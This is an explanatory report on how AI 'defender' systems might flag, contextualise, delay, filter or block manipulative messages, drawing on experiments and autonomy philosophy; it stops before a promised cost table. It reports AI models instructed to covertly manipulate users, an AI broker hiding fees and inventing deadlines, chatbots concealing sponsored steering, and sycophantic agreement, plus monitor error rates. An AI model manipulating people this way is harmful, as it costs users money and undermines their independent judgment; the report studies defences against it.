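# Protective AI interventions against manipulation, from warnings to blocking

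## What the interventions are and what they protect against

Protective AI interventions against manipulation are the steps an AI system can take when a person, or another AI system, tries to steer someone by deception or pressure. They range from showing a short warning beside a message to blocking the message before anyone reads it. Older protections of this kind include spam filters, fraud alerts and cooling-off periods for large purchases. A language model can also follow a conversation as it unfolds and respond to what the other side has just written. In this report, the defender is the AI system that watches messages on the user's behalf and intervenes, and the manipulator is the person or AI system doing the steering.

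### Manipulation and rational persuasion

Many attempts to influence people need no intervention. A doctor who shows a patient trial results to recommend a drug is trying to change the patient's mind, and few people would want software to step in. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by the methods used. Rational persuasion tries to change beliefs or behaviour with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation tries to do so by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, in ways likely to damage the person's ability to decide well and independently.

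Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation. A message can also manipulate by playing on loneliness or fear without saying anything false, so a defender that only checks facts will miss some manipulation. Coercion falls outside the definition of manipulation because it works through threats or incentives that a person cannot realistically resist.

The definition also doesn't depend on the outcome. Honest persuasion can end badly. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who follows good advice to feed a child a nutritious meal, unaware that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) points out. A defender has to act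 before the outcome is known, so it has little choice but to judge the method.

An invented example shows how these methods can be combined. A user with $10,000 to invest asks an AI broker, a chatbot on a brokerage's website, to help choose among three funds that charge 0.2, 0.5 and 1.8 percent a year. The chatbot praises the fund with the highest fee and accurately cites its returns over the past three years, but leaves out the fee. It also says the offer closes tonight, although the fund accepts new money all year. If the user chooses this fund, they will pay about $180 in fees in the first year, instead of about $20 for the fund with the lowest fee.

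The returns are a reason the user can assess, though a weak one. Omitting the fee is misleading, and the deadline is what Akbulut and colleagues call false urgency, which means pressing people to decide by stressing a short time limit or creating a sense of scarcity. Most real messages are probably mixed in this way. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to maintain in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

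The fund case is based on a scenario that *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested with real participants. In it, an AI broker had a hidden goal of selling an inferior fund with a high broker fee. Across that scenario and three others, participants without a defender made the choice the AI was steering them toward 65.4 percent of the time. Some might have made the same choice without being steered, so the figure is an upper bound on the effect of the AI's steering.

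### How well AI systems manipulate people

Google DeepMind has run a much larger test, with a comparison group that talked to no AI. Its nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and used its Gemini 3 Pro model from late 2025. Participants first gave their view on a public policy, on how to split money between two funds, or on which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third then read flip cards that favoured one side. The others talked with the model for at least five exchanges while it covertly tried to win them over to one side. The researchers had told the model to use specific manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to invent misinformation or deceive in the other half. Participants then gave their view again and faced choices with small stakes, such as whether to put a bonus of about a dollar into the investment plan they had just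 settled on.

The model had its strongest effect in finance. Akbulut and colleagues looked at people who had initially put most of their money in the fund that the model or the flip cards argued against. Of these people, 65 percent switched to the promoted fund when the model had manipulative instructions, 62 percent when it had instructions not to deceive, and 35 percent with the flip cards. Behaviour changed less than opinion. In the two AI groups, 62 and 60 percent of participants staked their bonus, compared with 52 percent in the card group. On public policy, the model changed views and gained signatures for petitions, but it did not significantly increase donations.

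In health, manipulation mostly failed. The model with manipulative instructions got more people to switch supplements than the cards did (55 percent against 46). But in every group, roughly one participant in ten gave up bonus money for a trial of the supplement, and conversations with the model made people no more likely to ask for a health adviser. Without the manipulative instructions, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

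The health cards were written as reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which left the model less room to do better. Participants also found the model repetitive and unhelpful on health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safeguards on the subject made its conversation duller. A model without those safeguards might do better, so the results don't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health.

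These results measure all persuasion, not only manipulation. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for such tactics, against 8.8 percent when they had not, yet the outcomes seldom differed significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change of mind, while disparaging an out-group correlated with more. These correlations are fairly weak grounds for a general rule, but they suggest that the messages that look most manipulative may not be the ones that change people's minds most, which is a problem for a defender that has only the messages to go on.

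King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's own short account, cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting may not predict behaviour outside it. Research ethics also kept the stakes low. The studies do establish that an ordinary commercial model, given a covert goal, can shift financial choices much more than one-sided reading material does.

### The six interventions

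Suppose a defender is reading along as the broker makes its pitch. It has six kinds of response available, in the usual order from least to most intrusive:

1. A flag is a notice that a message may be manipulative, with little or no explanation, such as a yellow label reading "possible pressure tactic".
2. Context is added information about a message, such as its source, its tactic or a missing fact, that argues for no conclusion: the fund charges 1.8 percent a year and its prospectus gives no closing date.
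3. A counter-argument gives the user reasons or advice against what the message urges, for instance that the fee will probably eat up any advantage and a cheaper fund is the better choice.
4. Friction puts a delay or an extra step before the user can act and leaves every option open, as when the purchase button stays grey for an hour.
5. Silent filtering removes, demotes or rewrites content without telling the user in that instance, so that the broker's message arrives without the sentence about tonight.
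6. Pre-emptive blocking stops content or an action before it reaches the user or takes effect: the message never appears, or the purchase does not go through.

This order ranks the interventions by how much the defender changes what the user sees and can do. How much each one leaves to the user's judgment is a separate question. An intervention informs judgment when it gives users material they can weigh before deciding, and replaces judgment when the defender's assessment settles the outcome. If the user sees the three-word yellow label, has no idea what prompted it, and drops the fund at once, the defender has in effect made the decision. A block that states its reason and lifts with one tap might leave more of the decision to the user than that label did.

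Much therefore depends on whether the user can override an intervention, or set it aside, and how much time and effort that takes. An intervention can also be a false alarm, meaning that the message was not manipulative. If the fund really did close tonight, a defender that held up the purchase until morning would make the user miss the chance to invest.

### Who runs the defender

Several parties could run a protective intervention, and they differ in what they can see and do. A user's own assistant can follow the user across apps. The chatbot's maker can check the conversation within its own system. A platform such as a social network handles messages to millions of people and can remove those messages. A bank usually sees only the resulting payment, but it can hold it. A state can require any of the others to act.

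They also differ in what they stand to gain. The brokerage in the fund example earns the fee, so it has a reason to keep any defender it runs from intervening. Chatbot makers could have the same conflict of interest if they sell promotion inside conversations, because an effective defender would reduce those sales. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, with a random fifth of the catalogue designated as sponsored. People picked a sponsored book 61.2 percent of the time when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22.4 percent with ordinary search placement. When the chatbot was instructed to conceal its steering, fewer than one in ten people detected it.

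In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) describe a separate monitor they built, a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a second AI model detects a manipulative pattern in the chatbot's reply. They argue that a third party need not share the chatbot provider's incentives, whereas a chatbot checking its own replies does. But a separate monitor also means that someone else reads the conversation, and the researchers cite a survey in which 82 percent of participants rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They chose a classifier with openly available weights so that a later version could run on the user's own device, though the prototype still sent conversations to a server the researchers ran.

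A defender can be independent of the manipulator even if the same company made both. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, both were Google models, and the defender was the weaker one. It had its own instructions and a private channel to the user, never communicated with the manipulator, and could not block anything. This setup was enough to protect many participants. Two models from the same company may still share blind spots, so separate instructions are best treated as a minimum.

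### How the question arose in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, took up the problem before these experiments. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano examined the idea that for any strategy a hostile AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one. Persuasion may be one of the exceptions. If an AI serves whatever a person wants, an attacker does not have to outwit the AI if it can change what the person wants. In the fund example, a perfectly loyal assistant that carried out every instruction would buy the expensive fund once the broker had persuaded the user.

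Isolation would protect people from this kind of attack by restricting their conversations to settings controlled tightly enough to keep manipulation out. Christiano worries that people may refuse it because they would lose much of their ordinary contact with one another. Giving both sides equally capable AI might not restore the balance either, because persuasion may favour some goals over others. A person with complicated values and moral doubts gives an opponent many more openings for persuasion than an AI with one simple goal.

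*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) lists four kinds of intervention short of isolation. Developers could avoid building highly persuasive systems, or people could spend less time with them. Society could learn to tell manipulative systems from informative ones, then ban the manipulative ones or attach disclaimers to them. Individuals could filter what they read with AI tools that recognise manipulative content. Other aids could also help people, such as training in critical thinking or ways to verify that they are talking to a human. Barnes was most hopeful about the bans, disclaimers and personal filters, and doubted that the other aids would keep up as persuasion improved.

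In Barnes's account, people would need trustworthy filters before very persuasive systems become widespread, because after that whoever controls those systems may be able to co-opt any effort to certify AI as truthful. Barnes also describes a pessimistic scenario in which a well-meant defence could go wrong. Platforms under public pressure attach automated "context" to posts and tune it to whatever proves most effective against disinformation. The result is close to a system for persuading people of official opinion, so a defender can be independent of the manipulator without being neutral.

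Even a neutral defender needs to know which of the user's wishes to serve. Commenting on Christiano's post, the computer scientist Wei Dai argued that people make many kinds of mistakes about their own goals, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will serve them worse than one that acts on what they really want, especially when other AI systems are around to exploit the mistakes. Christiano replied that he meant the preferences a person would hold on reflection, such as staying in control and being well informed. Another commenter, Issa Rice, objected that reflection changes people's minds, so an AI that follows a person's reflective preferences is likely to displease them in the present. A user who wants the expensive fund late in the evening, with the deadline approaching, may not want it after a week with the fee table. A defender that stops the purchase is acting on a guess about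 what the user will think next week.

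## How to tell informing a person from deciding for them

A defender that delays a purchase overnight might be deciding for the user or only giving them time to think. The order from flag to block doesn't show which, because it ranks all six interventions only by severity. Two older scales also rank options along a single line. Governments use one to compare public health policies, and engineers use the other to divide work between a person and a machine. Later writers found that both scales left out important differences, most of which also matter for a defender.

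### The Nuffield ladder and its critics

*Public health* (2007), a report by the British Nuffield Council on Bioethics, describes an "intervention ladder" with eight rungs. On the lowest rung, a government does nothing or only monitors the situation. On the second it provides information, as in a campaign to get people walking, and on the third it enables choice, for example by building cycle lanes. The next three rungs guide choice. A government can change the default, so that a restaurant serves a healthy side dish unless the diner asks for chips; offer incentives, such as a tax break on bicycles for commuters; or impose disincentives, such as a tax on cigarettes. On the seventh rung it restricts choice, perhaps by removing unhealthy ingredients from food, and on the eighth it eliminates choice, as when it isolates patients with an infectious disease.

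The higher a policy sits on this ladder, the more it intrudes on individual freedom and the stronger the justification it needs. The Council presented the ladder as a way to compare alternatives, "not a formulaic device". It also pointed out that doing nothing is itself a value judgement. For example, a government that sets no speed limit may be leaving people to die on the roads. A defender that stays quiet while the broker leaves out the 1.8 percent fee is also making a value judgement.

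In *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015), Griffiths and West object that the ladder treats every intervention as a loss of autonomy, so people always have the most autonomy when others leave them alone. They call this an extreme "negative liberty" view, meaning that it equates freedom with the absence of interference. They propose a two-sided ladder, on which an intervention can add to autonomy or take away from it, and argue that even John Stuart Mill's classic account of liberty would count some interventions as adding to autonomy.

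Mill's best-known case, in *On Liberty* (1859), is a person about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. Mill thought a bystander could seize them without really infringing their liberty, because they do not want to fall into the river. Philosophers call this soft paternalism, as opposed to hard paternalism, which overrides a choice the person made knowingly. The fund case is similar. A user who learns of the 1.8 percent fee can now accept or refuse it knowingly, so it would be odd to count telling them as even a small loss of freedom.

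Dawson (2016), in *Snakes and Ladders*, doubts that the rungs have a stable order. A cycle lane ranks above a leaflet, yet it restricts nobody and gives people a new option. Disincentives rank above incentives, but it is hard to see why taxing tobacco should be more objectionable than paying smokers to quit. Dawson concludes that there is no clear measure for ranking the rungs, only a vague sense that some policies are more restrictive than others.

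Dawson also distinguishes two readings of the advice to prefer the least restrictive option. A government can pick its goal first and then take the least intrusive means that achieves it well, or it can start with the mildest measure and move to a stronger one only when that has failed. Starting mild suits a case where a companion chatbot presses someone for weeks to buy a subscription, since a defender whose flag fails can try something firmer the next day. It is a poor fit for a single irreversible transfer of $10,000, because the defender learns that the flag failed only after the money is gone.

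Another drawback of mild measures, which the Council itself noted, is that information tends to help people who are already well off. A food label is useful only to someone who reads it, understands it and can act on it. A fee notice will probably be most useful to users who already know what a prospectus is, while a block would also protect the others. *Ladders and stairs* (Paetkau, 2024) adds that the ladder focuses blame on individuals and obscures systemic failings. That criticism fits all six of the defender's interventions, because they act on the user, or on what passes between the user and the broker, and leave the brokerage free to write the same pitch for the next customer.

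### Levels of automation

The engineers' scale measures something different. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were concerned with remotely operated undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and with how much of the work the computer should do. Their scale has ten levels:

- At level 1 the human does everything.
- At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion.
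- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a set time.
- At levels 7 to 9 it acts first. It then always informs the human, or informs them only if asked, or only if it decides to.
- At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human.

A higher level on this scale means that the computer does more of the choosing and acting. Levels 6 to 9 differ in whether the person has a chance to object and whether they find out what happened, two things the Nuffield ladder leaves out. But this scale leaves out how carefully the person reviews each suggestion, so an operator who studies every suggestion before approving it and one who approves everything unread are both at level 5.

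Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale of automation with four, one for each function a system can perform: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can be highly automated in one function and much less so in another.

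This helps explain why the six interventions are hard to rank. Silent filtering automates information gathering and leaves the choice of fund and the purchase to the user. A flag automates the analysis, since the defender assesses the message and reports only its verdict. A counter-argument also recommends a decision. Blocking a payment affects only the last function, after the user has read everything and made up their mind. This user at least knows what they wanted and can complain, while the user with the filtered message is free to act but relies on information that someone else has edited.

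Parasuraman and colleagues also observe that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them. They would judge a design first by its effect on human performance, and only then by factors such as its reliability and how serious its consequences are. By that standard, a defender that detects manipulation accurately could still protect users poorly if they stopped reading carefully once they had it.

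### Five questions about an intervention

Both scales suggest replacing the single ranking with several questions, each of which can have a different answer for the same intervention.

One test is whether the user can still see the original message. If the broker's message stays on the screen beside the warning, the user can compare the two and decide that the defender has misread it, but if the defender has rewritten the message, the user has only the defender's version. Removing part of a message can mislead more than removing all of it, because when the remaining text reads smoothly, the user has no sign that anything was removed.

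One test is whether the user knows that the defender intervened. Knowing that a filter is running is less informative than knowing that it acted on a particular message. For example, most people know that their email has a spam filter, but few could name what it caught yesterday.

One test is whether the intervention gives reasons the user can check. "Possible pressure tactic" gives only a verdict, while "The prospectus gives no closing date" gives a reason the user can check by opening the prospectus. A longer explanation isn't necessarily better, since a paragraph about the defender's advanced detection methods would still leave the user with nothing to check.

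Another question is how hard the intervention is to override. Overriding it can take a tap, an hour's wait or a phone call, or it can mean missing an offer. The difficulty also depends on the answers to the earlier questions. A user who doesn't know that a sentence is missing can't restore it, even if the settings menu makes that easy. A flag that gives no reason may be hard to disregard even when it is easy to dismiss, because the user has no argument to evaluate.

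What counts as manipulation depends on who sets the standard. The developer of a protective AI may follow a research definition, a platform may follow its own rules, and a legislature may count only manipulation that does significant harm, as the EU has done. Users' standards also differ. For example, someone who works in sales may regard "closing soon" as ordinary talk and want warnings only about outright falsehoods. Some interventions don't need a standard. A rule can delay every investment above $5,000 until morning without anyone deciding whether the broker's message was manipulative.

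The table gives the usual answers for each intervention.

| Intervention | Original visible? | User knows? | Checkable reasons? | Cost of an override | Whose standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Yes | Yes | Few or none | No effort, but little to go on | The defender's |
| Context | Yes | Yes | Yes, with no conclusion attached | None | The defender's in choosing the facts, the user's in weighing them |
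| Counter-argument | Yes | Yes | Yes, all pointing one way | No effort, though the user may feel a need to answer | The defender's |
| Friction | Yes | Yes | Only if the notice explains the delay | The wait or the extra step | The defender's, or nobody's if the delay applies to everyone |
| Silent filtering | No, or only in part | Not in that instance | No | High, since the user must first suspect something | The defender's, unless the user wrote the rules |
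| Pre-emptive blocking | No for a message, yes for a payment | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | From one tap to impossible | The defender's, a bank's or a legislature's |

Blocking is the least settled case, although it usually comes last when interventions are ordered from warnings to blocking. A payment block that comes with an explanation gives the user something to check, which a flag without an explanation does not.

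### Removing options or information

One way to tell when a defender has replaced the user's judgment is to look at what the user has lost. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein built their case for "nudges" on this approach in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge is any feature of how a choice is laid out that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing financial incentives. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. By extension, the options account holds that a defender replaces the user's judgment only when it takes away something the user could otherwise have chosen or seen.

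In *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991), the philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed judges who keep relevant evidence, such as a defendant's earlier crimes, from a jury that would probably give it too much weight. The judge decides for the jury what it should hear, to make the verdict more accurate. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended such practices in a 2013 book, arguing that people overrate their own reliability and so tend to turn down help that would make their beliefs more accurate. He concluded that others may sometimes impose that help without asking. Both philosophers acknowledge that these practices replace someone's judgment, and think that doing so can be justified.

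The main weakness of the options account is that a defender can steer a person without removing any options. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), who are critical of nudging, point out that many nudges work by using weaknesses such as inertia, procrastination and dislike of losses. Automatic enrolment in a pension plan raises participation because many people do nothing and so stay enrolled. If a defender preselected the cheapest fund on the broker's order form, many users would probably buy it even though all three funds were still visible. That method comes close to meeting the definition of manipulation that the defender is supposed to guard against.

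Supporters can reply that anyone who cares can still leave easily, and that a regulator can check whether an option is on the screen but not whether a customer reasoned well. The second point is strong when writing rules, but the first is weaker because an easy exit protects only those who notice they are being steered. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff note that nudges typically act on features people claim not to care about, such as the order of a list.

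### Changing beliefs without reasons

Another answer, the reasons account, looks at how the user's belief or choice changed. On this account, a defender replaces the user's judgment when the change comes through deference or habit instead of reasons the user has weighed. *Citizens Versus the Internet* (2020) traces nudging to the insight that it is possible to change behaviour without changing minds, and the critics object to nudging for that reason.

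Research on persuasion gives this some support. In two models that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff summarise, people work through an argument when the subject matters to them or they are motivated to. Otherwise they rely on cues such as the apparent expertise of the source. A bare flag gives them only a cue, whereas a counter-argument gives them reasons to work through. However, the philosopher George Tsai has argued that giving people reasons can be paternalistic too.

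Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's alternative to the nudge is the "boost", an intervention that improves a person's competence to choose and leaves the choice to them. Whoever offers a boost has to be open about its aim, because it works only if the person cooperates, and anyone who doesn't share the aim can decline. Some boosts last, while others help only in one setting. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) gives the example of lateral reading, in which professional fact-checkers search for what others say about a page's source before studying the page closely. A defender could teach the user to check funds this way, and the user could then manage without the defender.

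Herzog and Hertwig also describe a middle category, "educative nudges", which are mostly warnings, reminders and disclosures. The category is too broad here because it includes both a three-word label and a full fee table, and only the table gives the user anything to weigh.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling nudges from boosts by removing the intervention. If behaviour goes back to what it was, the intervention was a nudge, whereas the effects of a successful boost should persist. This is a good test of learning, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular choice was the user's own. Someone who reads the fees and picks the cheaper fund has made an informed purchase, even if they later forget doing so.

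The reasons account faces a harder problem, because deference is often sensible. People take a pharmacist's word about which drugs not to combine, and would be worse off if they insisted on reading the trials. If a defender is right about nine messages in ten and a user about six in ten, the user will make fewer mistakes by following the defender, so demanding reasons at every step seems to lead to more mistakes.

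The best reply is that trust can rest on reasons. Users who rely on a defender are exercising judgment, not just avoiding everything it flags, if they have seen its record, can ask why it flagged a message, and would ignore it given good evidence. False alarms can show the difference. Suppose a defender flags 100 offers, of which 80 are manipulative and 20 are honest. If users reject 70 percent of each kind, they lose 14 honest offers and have added nothing to the defender's verdict. If they reject 70 percent of the manipulative offers but only 20 percent of the honest ones, they lose four honest offers, and the gap between the two rates comes from their own judgment.

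### What the user would endorse on reflection

Both answers can seem to miss the point when someone wants help. A person who asks a friend to hide the cigarettes has lost an option and gained no reasons, yet few would say the friend had replaced their judgment. Much philosophical work on autonomy starts from cases like this. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), treats autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's own desires and to accept them or try to change them. On what we might call the endorsement account, a defender replaces the user's judgment only when the user would reject the intervention after thinking it over.

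*Are Health Nudges (Dis)Empowering?* (2026) describes a related proposal by Martin Binder and Leonhard Lades, "autonomy-enhancing paternalism," which favors interventions that make people better at reaching decisions they have critically reflected on. A defender following it would try to improve the user's thinking before the purchase, and so would rely less on guessing what the user would conclude.

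The endorsement account is weakest when it relies on predicting what the user would endorse. Anyone can claim that the user would agree on reflection, and the broker could claim it about the expensive fund. Christiano's worry about attackers who change what a person wants also applies, because a customer whom the broker has fully convinced may think hard about the defender's warning and still reject it.

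John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) suggests considering how a desire developed as well as its content. The test is whether the person would have resisted that development had they been paying attention to it. A customer who found out that the broker had invented the deadline would probably reject the urgency they had felt, even if they still liked the fund. This lets the account handle the convinced customer, but the defender must now judge whether the user would have resisted that kind of influence, which again raises the question of whose standard defines manipulation.

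A more modest fix is to rely on what users have asked for. An instruction a user gave while calm is better evidence of what they want than a forecast of what they would say if they were calm. The instruction may be out of date, so the user needs a way to withdraw it.

### Where the accounts disagree

Many cases are easy to classify. On all three accounts, a notice that states the fee and leaves the message alone informs the user, while a secret, permanent block that the user would resent replaces their judgment.

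The three accounts disagree about a bare flag, which warns the user without giving reasons. On the options account it is harmless, since the user can freely dismiss it. On the reasons account it may be among the more intrusive interventions, because a user who obeys it has acted on a verdict they could not assess. How often people obey labels this way is an empirical question. On the endorsement account, much depends on whether the user wanted such warnings. A smoke alarm gives no reasons either, and people leave the building without feeling overruled. But they chose to live with one, they can look for smoke, and they lose only ten minutes to a false alarm. With a flag on a sales pitch, users often cannot check whether the warning is right, and sometimes they lose more if it is wrong.

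An hour's delay gives the user no reasons, but it doesn't push them towards a verdict either, so their decision may be more their own than one made after seeing a warning. Under the options account, the delay is acceptable if the offer is still open when the hour is up, but if the fund really does close before then, the delay has removed an option. Under the endorsement account, the answer can change between the evening, when the user wants to buy, and the next morning.

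The accounts disagree most about a silent filter that the user would endorse. Suppose a user tells their defender in January to strip countdowns and closing dates out of all sales messages, and in March the broker's pitch arrives without the sentence about tonight's deadline. On the options account, this is replacement, because the filter has removed information, and if the deadline was real the user may miss it without ever knowing. On the endorsement account, the filter is unobjectionable because the user asked for it. On the reasons account, the result is mixed. The filter has removed pressure, which was never a reason to buy, and the user can weigh fees and returns in peace. But the user now also believes there is no hurry, and their only reason for believing it is that nothing on the screen suggests otherwise.

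One might object that the endorsement account addresses whether the user gave permission, rather than who made the decision. A patient who consents to an operation allows the surgeon to make decisions but does not make them. Similarly, a defender that a user has authorised to replace their judgment still replaces it. The reply is that the user exercised their judgment in January, for many cases at once, and the filter only applies it.

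How convincing that is depends on what the instruction said. "Remove closing dates" leaves the defender almost nothing to decide, so the filtering in March does follow the user's judgment. "Remove anything manipulative" leaves the defender to decide what counts as manipulation in each message, where the user cannot see it. A weekly list of what the filter removed would help in either case, but it would reach the user after the offer had closed.

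## How sure the defender must be before it acts

A defender can only estimate whether a message is manipulative, so it can miss manipulation or raise a false alarm. How confident it needs to be depends on what it is about to do, because flagging a harmless message only takes a moment of the user's time, while blocking one can cost them an investment.

### What detectors read and what they estimate

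Most recently tested detectors are general-purpose language models given written instructions on what to look for. The simplest design judges one exchange at a time. In the cartoon-dog monitor that Poonsiriwong and colleagues built, Llama 3.3 70B received the user's latest message and the chatbot's reply, along with definitions of five tactics such as hollow flattery and favouring one brand. It returned a label quickly enough for the dog to bark before the user answered. A detector like this has trouble with manipulation that builds up slowly. If the broker in the fund example never mentions the 1.8 percent fee, no single reply looks wrong.

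Reading the whole conversation solves that problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had a model rate how far transcripts from the chatbot Claude risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 percent of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, added a step in which the model summarises each participant's goals, then uses the summary to judge the dialogue. But by the time a transcript is complete, the user may already have acted.

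A defender can also reread the whole conversation after each new message. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) compared this with a single reading at the end, using 300 invented conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams. Neither method worked better for all five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified what was wrong in 81 percent of scams when it reread after each message and in 63 percent when it read only the finished transcript. GPT-4o did better with the finished transcript, at 50 percent compared with 34 percent. Rereading after each message also gave the models several chances to respond, so these differences can't be attributed solely to how much text the models saw.

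A defender could instead predict how a message will affect the user, whatever tactics it contains. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people discussed everyday questions with GPT-4o, which had a hidden aim in some groups. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then ran existing detection methods on the conversations. Eight of the nine resulting measures barely correlated with how far beliefs moved, and the ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

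Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the belief change directly, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Their typical error was still about 20 points. Since the real changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, guessing the average change for every participant would have been only slightly less accurate. The models also read each conversation after it had ended, whereas a defender would have to predict the change before the user saw the message.

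Even a perfect prediction of how much a message will change someone's belief wouldn't settle whether to intervene, because good evidence can also move a belief by 30 points. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative cues separately from changes in belief or behaviour. A defender needs to assess both the method, to judge whether a message is manipulative, and the likely effect, to judge how much harm is at stake.

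### How often detectors are wrong

The dog's classifier shows how performance can drop between a trial and real use. In a selection test, it was the best of nine models, matching the researchers' script on 92 percent of 90 turns and raising false alarms on 5 of the 60 neutral ones. In the experiment, each participant saw 28 replies, 10 of them scripted to contain a manipulative tactic. On average, the classifier missed about 1.3 of those 10 and flagged about 4.4 of the other 18, so its false-alarm rate rose from 8 percent to about 25 percent. A few of these alarms may have been correct, because the chatbot improvised its wording, but human coders found a manipulative tactic in only 2 percent of the neutral turns they checked.

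In Pi and Becker's study with Bettison, the share of malicious AI assistants that a detector missed depended heavily on how it was asked to respond. Simulated users faced eight decisions, from what to eat for lunch to whether to report misconduct at work, and a fifth of the assistants had instructions to lead users to a choice that contradicted the users' goals. The detector missed 73 percent of these malicious assistants when it had to answer yes or no, but 20 percent when it gave a score from 0 to 10 and the researchers used a cut-off of 2.

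That improvement came with a rise in false alarms, from 15 to 129 among about 6,520 conversations with benign assistants. Nearly half of the 129 came from the workplace dilemma, where an honest adviser might also bring up the risk of retaliation. Pi and colleagues picked the cut-off that worked best on these same conversations, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The study also used older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

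The same trade-off appears across models. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models that monitor other AI systems for misbehaviour, found that monitors with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (a correlation of −0.54). Asking monitors to provide evidence made them miss fewer violations of safety rules and permissions, but it sharply increased false alarms. The correlation is only moderate, and some models did well on both measures.

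Models varied widely in how they handled the rental scams. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, never intervened. Llama 3.1 8B intervened in 24 percent of the scams and 32 percent of the legitimate conversations, so its warnings were worse than useless. It also reacted to tone, intervening in 17.5 percent of scams with neutral wording and 32.5 percent of those that sounded like typical scams, although the underlying fraud was the same. GPT-4o intervened in 55 percent of scams and 20 percent of legitimate conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 96 percent of scams and 1.7 percent of legitimate conversations, and its interventions in scams always came before the request for documents and money. However, the scammers followed fixed scripts and couldn't adapt to a suspicious listener.

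A defender that explains its interventions also has to be sure of the reason as well as the danger, because it can be right to intervene and wrong about why. Claude named the wrong problem in 36 of its 231 interventions. In all but one of these, the contact could be who they claimed to be but had no control over the home on offer. If the defender tells the user to check who the agent is, the user may find a real letting agent and pay the fee. A block would still protect this user.

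### Why most marked messages can be honest

When manipulation is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest messages than manipulative ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 messages are manipulative, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 18 manipulative messages and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so only about 27 percent of the messages it flags are manipulative.

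The table applies the same calculation to some of the measured error rates. The figures are rounded.

| Detector | Caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Share of marked messages that are manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Dog monitor in live use | 17 | 241 | 7% |
| Yes-or-no question, simulated users | 5 | 2 | 70% |
| Score from 0 to 10, simulated users | 16 | 19 | 45% |
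| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rental scams | 19 | 16 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rental scams | 5 | 310 | 2% |

These comparisons are rough. The dog judged single replies and the others judged conversations, and all the experiments contained far more manipulation than one case in 50. Claude's false-alarm rate comes from a single mistake in 60 legitimate conversations. If the true rate were 5 percent, which is within the margin of error, the share of Claude's alarms that are correct would drop from 54 to 28 percent.

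The rate of manipulation is uncertain and varies by subject. The closest large measurement comes from Sharma and colleagues, who examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076 percent of them. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. These figures are only a proxy for manipulation, because the most common pattern was a chatbot agreeing too readily with what the user already believed.

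Still, the two rates show how much the setting affects how often a mark is correct. At a rate of 0.076 percent, only about 1 in 75 of the example detector's marks would be correct, compared with 61 percent at a rate of 8 percent. The detector is equally accurate in both settings.

### When a flag or a block is worth it

The defender decides whether to act on a mark by comparing the harm an intervention prevents when the message is manipulative with the harm it does when the message is not. The values below are illustrative, and p is the chance that a message is manipulative.

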